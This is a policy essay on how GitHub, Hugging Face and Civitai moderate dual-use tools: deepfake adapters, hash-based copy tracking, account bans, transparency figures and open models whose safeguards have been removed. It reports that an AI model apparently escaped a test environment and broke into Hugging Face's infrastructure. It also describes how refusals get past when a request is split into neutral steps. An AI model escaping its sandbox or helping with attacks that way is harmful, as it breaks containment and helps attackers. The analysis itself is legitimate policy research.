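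Identical files have the same hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, whatever their names. Civitai identified its models by their SHA256 hashes, and people could search the archivists' index by the same hashes, so most of the 5,000 copies were probably exact. Hugging Face already shows the SHA256 hash of each large file on the file's page. With a list of what Civitai had deleted, which the Zurich researchers had, Hugging Face could have recognised exact copies on upload without anyone reading a model card.

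Archivists could respond by altering the files, but then their index would stop matching, and users could no longer check that a copy was the original. People who download from strangers care about this check. The README of the returning face-swap add-on lists the hashes of its "safe-to-use" models for users to check when downloading from untrusted sources.

The parent model is the best remaining clue after further training. An adapter fits only base models whose layers match it, so a host can narrow down the parent from the file even if the model card is blank. Knowing the parent helps a host decide which models to check, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing. SDXL (a version of Stable Diffusion) and Flux were the base for about 65% of the 4,216 models that Cui and colleagues collected, and people also use both to make a great many harmless pictures.

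Tested behaviour is the only signal in the table that directly measures the capabilities a capability-based rule covers. However, a test result applies only to the version the host tested, a weakness that renaming doesn't expose. An uploader can submit weights that pass in January and replace them in February, keeping the same name, account and description. A host that tests only at the first upload would miss the replacement, so it has to test again whenever the files change.

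### Altered files and separate parts

Testing every version of every model is expensive, so a host with a capability-based rule will be tempted to test a model once and then block exact copies by hash. This works for the Civitai transfer but not for derivatives, because changing a single number among billions gives a file a completely different hash while the model behaves almost identically. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes a cycle in which people download open weights, modify them and upload the result, sometimes several times over. Each modified file falls outside the block list, whether or not the person meant to evade it.

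A host could measure how far an upload's weights are from those of a known model. Light training usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative stays close to its parent. The host then has to decide how close is too close, and a harmless derivative may be as close to the parent as a harmful one.

Splitting a project into parts is a harder problem, and it can happen without anyone intending it, because image models already come in parts. An adapter generates nothing without a base model. Suppose a host rejects any tool that produces a sexual picture with a matching face, as in AI Forensics' test. An adapter for an actress's face passes if it is run on a base model that can't draw nudity, because the woman it produces is recognisable but clothed. A pornographic generator without the adapter also passes, because it draws people who don't exist. The host has applied its rule correctly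 to both files, but a user can combine them to make the pictures the rule bans.

There are too many combinations for the host to test. If 5,000 adapters fit 100 versions of a base model, testing each file separately takes 5,100 tests and testing every pair takes 500,000. The host could instead run each adapter on one pornographic generator, but every adapter for a real face would then fail, including those of Putin, and the host would in effect have adopted Civitai's ban on models of real people.

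For adapters, it may be right to ban a function that one part has by itself, such as reproducing a named person's face, because that ban is much harder to get around by splitting a system into parts than a ban on the finished picture. But it protects celebrities best. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the fake sexual images and videos on the 4chan board showed people who were not public figures. Many of these need no adapter, since current tools can work from one photograph. The part that identifies the victim is then the photograph, which a host of downloadable models never sees.

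Instructions can be just as hard to classify. One of the two guides that Cui and colleagues found on the board was a general tutorial for Wan, an open video model. It wasn't written for making fake nudes, so a host that banned it would be banning ordinary documentation.

This problem has come up before with Yuzu, a Switch emulator. Yuzu never included the cryptographic keys that unlock games, so users had to supply their own. Nintendo argued that it was still "primarily designed" to get around copy protection, and GitHub took the copies down. But Yuzu has few uses without the keys, whereas a general image model has many uses without any particular adapter.

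### The cost of following copies

Hosts that track copies and accounts as well as names will catch more re-uploads, but they will also repeat more of their mistakes. A hash list matches copies of every file on it, whether or not the original removal was right. Civitai deleted models of consenting people and political targets along with the rest. If Hugging Face had imported Civitai's list, it would have imported those decisions, even though its own policy doesn't ban likenesses.

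Researchers risk being flagged because their materials resemble the ones they study. The Zurich spreadsheet, which let a reporter hold a company to account, contained the names, old addresses and hashes of deleted models. The archivists' index held much the same information, and it let people download fake-nude tools. Software that looked for lists of banned hashes would flag both, so a person would have to check who keeps each list and for whom.

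Acting against whole accounts is riskier still. In late August 2025 Roelof Temmingh, who created the investigation software Maltego, was compiling a page of tools for researching names, emails and crypto wallets when his company's GitHub account disappeared from public view. According to Indicator's *GitHub restricting accounts with OSINT and dark web resources* (2025), the same thing happened to a Russian cyber intelligence researcher and an information security professional in India, and none of the three was warned. Indicator counted at least half a dozen affected repositories or accounts.

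The same year, GitHub removed everything the developer Lyall had published, including patches that let major games run on very wide screens. Lyall didn't know why and appealed, according to PC Gamer's *An MVP of ultrawide patches for triple-A games*. 404 Media's *Content Moderation* page summarises another case, in which GitHub banned or suspended dozens of accounts belonging to people who modify adult games. One account held the work of more than 30 contributors in more than 40 repositories, so a single decision removed projects by people nobody had accused of anything.

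GitHub didn't explain these decisions publicly, so it isn't clear that any of them came from tracing copies or linked accounts. They do show how much damage an account-level mistake can do. In the 2024 discussion of its deepfake rule, GitHub promised users a chance to appeal and to refute or fix violations. But for someone like Temmingh, whose links all stopped working at once, a warning beforehand would have been more useful than an appeal afterward. A host can skip the warning when an upload has the same hash as something it has already reviewed and banned. If the only evidence is a shared account or a similar parent model, the host would do better to restrict the one repository, tell the owner why, and leave the rest of the account alone until a person has looked.

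## What platforms have removed and what they have left up

To judge how a host applies its rules, an outsider needs to know what it removed, what prompted staff to look, which clause they applied and which similar projects they left alone. GitHub publishes much of this for copyright disputes and very little for anything else. Hugging Face's record consists mostly of individual cases that researchers and journalists noticed.

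### GitHub's totals

GitHub publishes charts and downloadable data about its removals on its Transparency Center website. The largest numbers there concern copyright. In 2025 GitHub processed 2,661 copyright notices affecting 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. That is 52% more repositories than in 2024, but only about one in 11,000 of the projects on GitHub.

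A few notices account for much of the total, because GitHub can apply one notice to every fork of a project, as it did with Yuzu. Nearly half of the repositories taken down that year, 23,387, were removed in August and November, and TorrentFreak suspects that a small number of bulk complaints were responsible. The same thing had happened a year earlier, when notices rose only from 964 to 1,041 between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, but the number of projects taken down nearly tripled, from 6,358 to 18,472. In *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform*, GitHub attributed the jump largely to a single takedown. Nintendo's notice about Yuzu, which covered 8,535 repositories, would account for about 70% of the increase.

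In 2026, one takedown notice affected more repositories than all the notices of 2025 combined. It concerned four files in Wand-Enhancer, a program that unlocks the paid features of an app for cheating in single-player games. Van der Sar reports in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* that GitHub applied the notice to the project's whole fork network. The original project is still online without the four files. The number of repositories taken down therefore depends much more on how often people have copied a project than on how strict GitHub is.

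Most copyright notices allege plain copying and have little to do with dual-use code. The exceptions are circumvention claims, which allege that a program breaks copy protection. GitHub received 645 of these in 2025, ten times as many as in 2020. Part of the growth comes from a question about circumvention added to the complaint form in 2022, the year the number rose from 92 to 365. In its April 2026 *Developer policy update*, GitHub attributed the 2025 record to a few very large takedowns. That would explain the number of repositories taken down better than the number of claims, since a notice counts once however many repositories it covers.

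GitHub has lawyers and engineers review circumvention claims, and it leaves a project up if they can't tell whether the claim is valid. It also set up a million-dollar fund to help developers defend themselves. Gorwa and Veale counted more than forty cases between June 2021 and September 2023 in which GitHub offered to connect a project's owner with legal help before taking the project down. So GitHub examines what some programs do after a complaint, at a rate of fewer than two a day.

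### The removals GitHub does not break down

GitHub reports removals for abuse separately. Its *2022 Transparency Report* (2023) defines abuse as any violation of the company's Acceptable Use Policies "except for spam, phishing, and malware". The count therefore omits projects removed for spreading malware, and probably exploits like Jang's. It should include tools removed for making NCII, but GitHub sorts the cases by the action it took, such as hiding an account or disabling a project. It doesn't say which policy each case broke, so there are no separate totals for the exploit rule and the synthetic media rule.

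GitHub disabled 4,507 projects for abuse in 2022. The front page of its *Transparency Center* later listed 30,371, alongside copyright figures that match those for 2024. The synthetic media rule took effect in May 2024, but it is unlikely to have caused this nearly sevenfold rise because it targets a fairly small group of deepfake projects. The rise could equally reflect harassment, impersonation or one abuser using a script.

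The figures on appeals are also hard to interpret. GitHub promises that a person will decide every appeal. If the reviewer made the original decision and wants to uphold it, a second staff member independently reviews the case. In 2022 the company reinstated six of the 4,507 projects it had disabled for abuse. It restored access at a much higher rate for people who had only lost access to their accounts, 58 of 428.

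Six reinstatements might mean that staff were almost always right, or that few owners appealed, perhaps because opening a new account was easier. The success rate of abuse appeals is unknown because GitHub published the number of reinstatements but not the number of appeals. It published both for accounts restricted under US trade sanctions, where 763 users appealed and 603 won. A reinstatement doesn't always mean that GitHub made a mistake, because many users get their accounts back by deleting the offending content and promising not to repeat it.

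EU law could fill some of these gaps. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that removes or restricts an upload generally has to send the uploader a statement of reasons. In it, the host must give the facts behind its decision, name the law or the clause of its terms that it relied on, and say whether it acted on a complaint or on its own initiative. Online platforms, apart from small companies, must also file their statements in a public European Commission database. Gorwa and Veale think Hugging Face has fewer than the 45 million monthly EU users that would make it a very large platform under the Act, but is still subject to the Act's general duties.

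Such statements would record what prompted each removal and which rule the host applied, which GitHub's totals do not. They would not show what a host reviewed and kept, because a host that rejects a complaint has to explain its decision only to the person who complained.

### Singing presidents

Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in June 2022 in response to public criticism from researchers. Its terms of service, then a year old, allowed it to remove anything at its "sole discretion" if it had "a concern". Some of the evidence came from a graduate student who tried the demo four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and a tweet about climate change produced a conspiracy theory about Jews. This was a small test of the model's capabilities, but Hugging Face had no rule to apply to the result. The content policy it published that August set guidelines for comments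 and discussions but left models and datasets to a public consultation. Hugging Face first put all of them under one list of restrictions in June 2023.

The new list was tested that year when Hugging Face removed two voice models, "XiJinPing_Singing" and "WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4". The models apparently let users generate singing in the voice of China's president, whose critics compare him to Winnie the Pooh. Hugging Face cited the licence of the underlying voice-conversion software, which forbids "religious and political activities", and its own terms, which forbid impersonating people without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the site still hosted models that did essentially the same thing with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president.

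The licence might explain the difference if the Biden models used other software. The consent rule can't explain it unless Biden had given his consent. 404 Media asked whether Hugging Face was treating models of Xi differently, since China had recently blocked the site and the company had called the block "regrettable". It is also possible that someone asked Hugging Face to remove a Xi model and nobody asked about Biden. The company keeps a public folder of takedown requests, which includes one for the Xi model dated August 22, 2023. Hugging Face had redacted parts of it, so Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether it came from the software's owner, a government or someone else. There was no request for the Winnie the Pooh model. By November 2023 the folder held ten requests, for a site with more than 300,000 models.

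GitHub had faced a similar demand in January 2021. The Beijing Network Industry Association asked it to remove programs that imitated Xi's voice, saying they harmed China's "national honor and interest". GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide, and Gorwa and Veale could still open many of them from Europe. If a project breaks a country's law but not GitHub's own terms, GitHub restricts it only in that country and publishes the request. Hugging Face treated the Xi models as violations of its terms, so they became unavailable worldwide.

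The voice software's licence is a purpose-based rule written by someone other than Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy bans content that violates "an applicable License", and the company has no fixed list of licences it will enforce. The licence for Baichuan 2, a popular Chinese language model, forbids users to break Chinese law. The licence for Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi, forbids harming "living beings in any way". If Hugging Face enforced these licences as readily as it enforced the voice software's, it could be applying Chinese law to a user in Canada. Restrictions of this kind were also spreading. The OpenRAIL licences, a family that prohibits specific harmful uses and that Hugging Face promoted, covered 0.5% of the platform's model repositories in late September 2022 and almost 10% four months later.

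### What happened after journalists sent links

Hugging Face already had a written ban on sexual content made without consent when models deleted from Civitai turned up there in July 2025. Its executives had called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in *Teen Vogue* the year before. Yet its staff removed only some of the models that Transformer sent them links to.

Hugging Face didn't explain its choices. Staff may have judged each file by its own label, removing the models with explicit names and keeping doubtful ones such as the video model. But in a brief further search, Transformer found many more models from the same uploaders that were clearly for deepfake pornography. Tousignant, the company's spokeswoman, didn't answer when asked whether staff looked for such models themselves or relied on reports from others.

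On July 28, 2026, *Wired* reported on AI Forensics' audit of image-editing Spaces. Two days later, US Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, sent a letter of complaint to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. According to the letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors had adopted, and had reportedly said it was working on the problem. It had also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

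Hassan asked for answers by August 20. Some of the questions concerned the period before the audit:

- What review did a Space go through before the public could use it?
- How did staff check that Spaces followed the rules, and how did they identify prompts that broke them?
- Were there extra safeguards against NCII and against sexual content involving minors?

Hassan asked Hugging Face for a timeline for closing the gap, and asked whether the company had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs and what had stopped it. Hassan also asked who is responsible for preventing misuse of a Space, since Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and outside service providers may all help run it. Finally, Hassan asked how people can tell Hugging Face that somebody has used one of its tools to make a fake sexual image of them.

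Reporting an AI tool is harder than reporting a video. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself usually has only the picture, which doesn't show which program made it. She can complain to the site that displays it, but she can't send Hugging Face a link to a Space she has never seen. A host that waits for complaints will therefore hear about models named after actresses far more often than about a general-purpose image editor that somebody used on a classmate.

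### Who has to ask

Several of the best-documented cases have enough detail to compare what prompted the host to act and what ground it gave.

| Case | What prompted action | Ground the host gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: copies of DeepNude, 2019 | Users' reports | Ban on sexually obscene content | Removed, but several copies were online in late 2023 |
| GitHub: youtube-dl, 2020 | Legal notice from the record industry | Copy-protection law | Removed, then restored |
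| GitHub: Exchange exploit, 2021 | Attacks in progress | Ban on active exploits | Removed, then allowed back |
| Hugging Face: GPT-4chan, 2022 | Researchers' public criticism | No specific rule | Blocked |
| Hugging Face: Xi Jinping voices, 2023 | A takedown request for one of the two models | Software licence and lack of consent | Removed, while Biden models stayed |
| Civitai: models of real people, 2025 | Payment companies | Ban on a function | Removed across the site |
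| Hugging Face: celebrity models, 2025 | Links from journalists | Its guidelines in general | Some removed |

Most of these cases began with an outsider's complaint or criticism, and the project's name or publicity made it easy to identify. DeepNude's name describes what it does, and Kilcher had announced GPT-4chan in a video. Neither was true of the Exchange exploit, which GitHub connected with attacks already in the news. Only Civitai removed models for having a particular function, and it did so because its card processor was about to drop it.

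Civitai's earlier rules depended even more directly on labels. In 2023, it sent images to a human moderator if they came from a model that the uploader had "marked as representing" a real person or a minor. Gorwa and Veale doubted that anyone who wanted to make abusive images would volunteer for review.

A platform's response also depends on who complains. Around the end of 2022, the artist SamDoesArts objected to a model on Civitai that imitated his style. Civitai emailed him that his complaint had inspired more such models, that it would keep them, and that it would run a contest with prizes for the best imitation. Staff later called this a "snarky retort" meant to further the conversation. When a card processor complained about the site in 2025, Civitai adopted a new content policy.

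Hosts run some automatic tests, but these rarely apply to dual-use code. GitHub uses PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, to scan images for known child abuse material. In 2022 it scanned millions of images and confirmed one offending account. Reports from people led to six more referrals to the American clearing house for such cases. Hugging Face's malware scans don't check for models that make non-consensual material, and eSafety cites reports that users have uploaded such models.

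### Three million models and a short list

Hugging Face's reply that it cannot filter everything is partly right, because even an excellent test would produce mostly false alarms across three million models. Gorwa and Veale liken judging what a model might do to the hardest decisions social networks make, such as whether to remove a political leader's account. Social networks make such decisions rarely and put far more work into them than into routine removals.

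This excuses Hugging Face for missing a file called "Test model" among millions. It doesn't explain why some models stayed up after Transformer had sent the addresses, when Hugging Face no longer had to search for them, or why the uploaders kept their accounts, at least in the weeks when Transformer was checking.

The argument also wrongly assumes that a host must test everything or nothing. GitHub's experts review several hundred circumvention claims a year. If Hugging Face gave the same attention to its 600 most popular image tools, it would cover the ones most visitors are likely to find, so a lack of staff can't explain why it doesn't know which of them will undress a person.

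### What the press is likely to miss

The cases in the table are a tiny and biased sample. Even if journalists had written about thirty of the projects GitHub disabled for abuse in 2024, that would be about one in a thousand. Journalists write about removals that look unfair and harmful projects that are still up, not about an undressing tool that a moderator deletes an hour after somebody reports it.

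This record probably exaggerates how often enforcement fails. The roughly 5,000 celebrity models that 404 Media counted were about one in 400 of those on Hugging Face, if the site then had the two million models that eSafety cites. The record certainly exaggerates the influence of the press, since cases usually enter it because a journalist or researcher took them up. Ordinary users may prompt many more removals through the report button. The same bias could hide removals based on function. If Hugging Face quietly tested a Space and took it down, its owner might be the only outsider who knew.

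On a site with millions of uploads, a reporter can nearly always find one still online that closely matches something staff removed, even if staff decide every case they see in the same way. The Biden models are weak evidence of favouritism because nobody showed that staff had looked at them. The celebrity models are stronger evidence of poor enforcement, since Hugging Face had the links and left some of the models up.

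Hassan's letter asks Hugging Face for two numbers that would not depend on press reports. The first is how many Spaces and other tools it has identified as capable of generating NCII, and the second is how many it has removed or otherwise acted against. If the first number is close to zero, Hugging Face has not been testing. If the first is large and the second is small, the company knows what the tools can do and has decided to keep most of them. That may be defensible for a general photo editor with a working filter, but it is much harder to defend for one without a filter.

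## Frontier weights under a purpose rule

Most projects in these disputes had one recognisable function, such as swapping faces or exploiting a flaw in an email server. Developers train a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, to do as many things as possible, so the same weights can help someone mark homework, repair a program or break into a company's network. If the developer publishes the weights, a host with a purpose-based rule has to work out what they are for.

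A purpose-based rule judges a model by what it was designed for. For frontier models that is nearly always general use, so they pass. Hugging Face, for example, restricts content "designed to" damage systems or break into them, and developers of frontier models don't design them for that. A more capable model can do more harm, but this doesn't change what its developer intended. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Even if that gap closed, a purpose-based rule would treat the open models the same way.

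### A model trained to find security flaws

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes closer than most original models to having a suspicious purpose. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so the model was designed partly for that purpose.

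Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) instead presents the model mainly as a tool for coding and long tasks, and lists an "Emergent Cyber Capability" that "developed faster than we expected". Both accounts may be true, since a company can train a model to find flaws and still be surprised at how well it exploits them.

A moderator would probably reach the same decision on either account. Defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, and Z.ai stated a defensive purpose. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted to give open-source developers and smaller security teams advanced defensive tools, which a few closed-model companies otherwise control. GLM-5.3 therefore passes the purpose rule. The Hugging Face page for its weights showed 410,074 downloads in one month.

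Z.ai clearly foresaw misuse, since it delayed the release, but Hugging Face's clause covers only models designed to cause harm. Under a rule about foreseeable misuse, like the one the EU now applies to image systems, the decision would depend on Z.ai's safeguards. Z.ai told Reuters that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights that others would download.

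Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, would regulate applications and leave the original models open. He compares applications to cars on the road, where harm happens and the law already applies. The Next Web called the argument self-serving because Hugging Face distributes those models. The argument works well for Delangue's own example of an AI hiring tool, since the employer who uses the tool has to obey employment law. It works less well for a criminal who runs downloaded weights on a private machine, because nobody may be able to identify the application or its operator until after the attack.

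### Altered models on Hugging Face

Purpose-based rules start to affect frontier weights when someone other than the developer modifies the weights. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can alter them so that the model stops refusing. The resulting safeguard-removed model keeps most of the original's abilities, but its maker set out to remove the refusals and often says so in the model's name.

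The number of these models has grown quickly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of the most common kind, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for Transformer, reported more than 6,500 in July across several tags that mean someone has removed a model's safeguards. Hugging Face then had about 2.9 million models, according to Bouchaud and Semenzin, so roughly one in 450 carried such a tag. The true share may be higher, because the count depends on uploaders tagging their own work. Not all of these are frontier models, because people also use these tags for small models that run on a laptop.

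In early October, Hugging Face took down one of them, an altered version of a leading open-weight model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that several other models by the same uploader were still on the site in November. One was altered from the same parent model and had nearly the same name, without the words about offensive use. Visitors had to accept conditions before opening its files, and its maker claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

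Other uploaders' models also stayed up, including some that they openly marketed for attacks. The makers of one described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it had generated working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a victim types, in their tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model with this kind of branding and not the others.

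Hugging Face evidently doesn't treat removing safeguards as a violation in itself, because its staff could find thousands of these models by searching the site's own tags. The October case looks more like a decision about marketing, but if that was the reason, the company has applied it unevenly. Staff may not have seen the other models, at least before a reporter asked. They may not have relied on the "designed to" clause, since ConductAtlas notes that the policy also lets Hugging Face act case by case on material outside its listed categories.

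### Three readings of "designed to"

Moderators could read the clause in at least three ways. They could treat removing safeguards as a harmful purpose in itself. They could ban only models marketed for attacks. Or they could allow a model with its safeguards removed whenever the uploader says it is for research or authorised security testing. The table applies each reading to the same set of uploads.

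| Upload | Removing safeguards is a harmful purpose | Only marketing for attack counts | A stated research or testing use is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original general model | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Safeguards removed, no purpose given | Goes | Stays | Goes, unless the uploader adds a statement |
| Safeguards removed, "for authorised testing" | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Safeguards removed, marketed for attacks | Goes | Goes | Goes, unless the uploader adds a statement |

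All four uploads could have almost the same abilities, but the original model in the top row would refuse some requests that the others would answer.

### Removing safeguards as a harmful purpose

The argument for the strictest reading is that the alteration has one obvious effect. It makes the model answer requests that the developer trained it to refuse because they looked harmful. A moderator could infer the purpose from that effect, as GitHub could with DeepNude.

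Critics of these models object most to large-scale distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward grants that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering finished models to everyone. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the Transformer investigation, says that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, worries more about tone. Hunter told NPR that some altered models cheerfully encourage a user who proposes to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further.

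The evidence of misuse is anecdotal. The Michigan Public story cites someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended a tool for removing safeguards to someone who wanted to make scam calls. Nobody can say how common such misuse is, because people run these models on their own computers. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but nobody can check that for the same reason.

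The strict reading also fits the clause's wording badly. A model that answers every request will write erotica or discuss drugs as readily as it writes malware, and its maker may have had no interest in computers. Weidmann says removing safeguards "turns a model into an answering machine", and compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use.

Another difficulty is that an original model may already do the dangerous work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, with its refusals intact. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It never refused on ten longer tasks in which it had to develop exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI concluded that the safeguards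 don't fully prevent help with attacks when nobody frames the task as malicious.

GLM-5.2 in effect applied its own purpose-based rule to its users, with the usual weakness that a skilled attacker can get help by describing each step neutrally. An altered copy therefore adds little for that attacker. It adds much more for someone who asks outright for ransomware and would not know how to divide the job into innocent-looking parts. If a host removed the altered copy and kept the original, it would mainly inconvenience this second kind of user.

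### What defenders need

Defenders also want models that don't refuse, and Hugging Face has needed one itself. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. According to The Stack, OpenAI later said that its unreleased models had done it after escaping a test environment to look for a solution to a cybersecurity benchmark. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff needed a model to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands and malicious code.

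Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

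Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that unrestricted open-weight models are vital for cyberdefence. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, wrote in its newsletter, The Batch, that the episode was a clear example of open models making defence easier. Both have a point about open weights, but the episode is weaker support for hosting models with their safeguards removed. GLM-5.2 was an original model that Hugging Face had not altered, so even a host applying the strictest reading of the purpose rule would have carried it. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on commercial services.

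The need for altered models could grow if developers train originals to refuse more. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's safeguards can distinguish attacks from bug-fixing, teaching and authorised testing. If they fail at this, as the commercial ones did, defenders will want a version without the refusals, because they can't switch off refusals that are part of the weights. Woodward objects to distribution at scale but accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, lists catching criminals among the legitimate uses, and Hunter suggests that police could use such models to simulate terrorist attacks.

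The alternative is for developers to choose who gets an unrestricted model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that earlier in 2026 the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Anthropic distributes Mythos 5, a version of its Fable 5 model without the safety filters, to roughly 150 organisations through an invitation-only programme. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, Hugging Face fit neither of the programme's categories, cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, so it had only Fable 5 when it was attacked. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its own programme, but that doesn't help the next victim. The best argument for letting a public host carry these tools is that nobody knows in advance who will need them.

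### Marketing and stated uses

A ban on marketing these models for attacks would leave most of them available to defenders. It also fits the clause's wording better, because a maker who advertises a model for breaking into systems has stated the purpose the clause requires. The ban resembles the Grokster rule on promoting piracy. NPR notes that the *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar power, under which hosts can limit access to models specifically trained for "harmful purposes".

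But marketing can be ambiguous too. Penetration testers call their work "offensive security", so the name of the model that Hugging Face removed could have been meant for them. A boast about working ransomware is harder to explain that way, although testers do sometimes imitate a ransomware attack to see how a client responds. A moderator would want to check the context, as GitHub's moderators do, before concluding that "offensive" meant criminal.

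A rule that accepted a stated research use as sufficient would settle these doubts in the uploader's favour. GitHub comes close to this, and said in 2024 that its media rule would generally not prohibit "uncensored" models shared for research. Nobody can tell from a file whether its user has permission to attack a system, so a statement of intended use may be all an honest maker can offer.

A dishonest maker can write the same statement in a few seconds. The conditions on the surviving version that Stokel-Walker found help a little, because each visitor has to make a promise too. A host could verify that visitors work in security, but it would have to decide who qualifies, and it could exclude small defenders as Anthropic's programme excluded Hugging Face.

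Some of the people who know the subject best are undecided. Andrew Arditi, who co-wrote the 2024 research behind the most common way of removing safeguards, told Transformer, "I honestly feel a bit torn." According to 何, Arditi wants a middle path between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions, and wants research on letting users customise a model without removing every safeguard. That might satisfy an incident responder who needs a model to read malicious code but not to plan a bombing. Hosts can't apply this approach to the models they have now, because most safeguard-removed models don't separate such uses.

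Of the three readings, the ban on marketing for attack is the closest to what Hugging Face wrote. If the company thinks removing safeguards is wrong in itself, it would do better to add a clause that says so. Uploaders would then know the rule, and the company would have to decide how to treat original models that developers never trained to refuse, which may behave much like the altered ones although nobody removed anything.

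### What uploaders learn from the October removal

Whatever Hugging Face's reasons were, other uploaders can see that a model with "attack" in its name disappeared while one with a similar name stayed. An uploader who wants to keep a model online would sensibly drop such words and change nothing else.

A stricter reading would make this worse. If Hugging Face removed every model with a tag that Stokel-Walker counted, uploaders could leave the tags off, and the official number of models with safeguards removed would fall from thousands to almost none while many of them stayed on the site. Reporters and researchers would lose their easiest way to measure the problem. Weidmann is also working to keep the tool for removing safeguards available in case hosts take such models down, so people could still make their own copies.

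Honest labels protect ordinary users as well. Someone building a homework helper for children needs to know whether a model still has its safeguards, and can't learn this from a file called "Test model". A host could instead require uploaders to disclose that they have removed a model's safeguards, put every disclosed model behind a log-in, and delete only the models whose uploaders hid the change. Uploaders would then lose less by disclosing the change than by being caught hiding it. But to catch anyone, staff would have to send harmful requests to models whose cards mention no alteration and see which ones answer.

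## Frontier weights under a capability rule

A capability-based rule would quickly settle the dispute over safeguard-removed models. Testers measuring a model's capabilities first suppress its refusals, so a copy that never refuses should score about the same as the original, and a host would have to keep both or reject both. People would still have to agree on what to measure, who runs the test, whether to repeat it for altered copies, and what to do with a model that scores too high.

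Z.ai answered most of these questions for itself with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when no host required it to.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced the model, it published the cyber scores that worried it. Selected security partners tried the model first, in controlled settings, and Z.ai planned to widen that group gradually during the two-week hold. One expert told Baptista and Chen that, to the expert's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release.

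Z.ai also said it would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. That can work for the service Z.ai runs on its own machines, but not for the download, because everyone gets the same weights and they contain everything the model can do. Z.ai apparently knew this. According to Axios, it admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

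DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while the larger model's weights were still on hold. Smaller models are usually less capable, which may be why Z.ai did not delay Flash, but a host with a capability-based rule would have to test both.

The main outside results appeared after the two weeks ended. CAISI published on September 17, Anthropic on September 29, and the security firm Irregular in late October. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation on October 30, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that the institute rated the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's. A host deciding at upload would have had little beyond Z.ai's own figures.

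### Counting arithmetic

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute rather than testing to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning along with the original training. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

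The Biden administration also chose 10^26 for an export rule in January 2025, which would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits of open models still outweighed the risks. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, days before most of its requirements would have applied.

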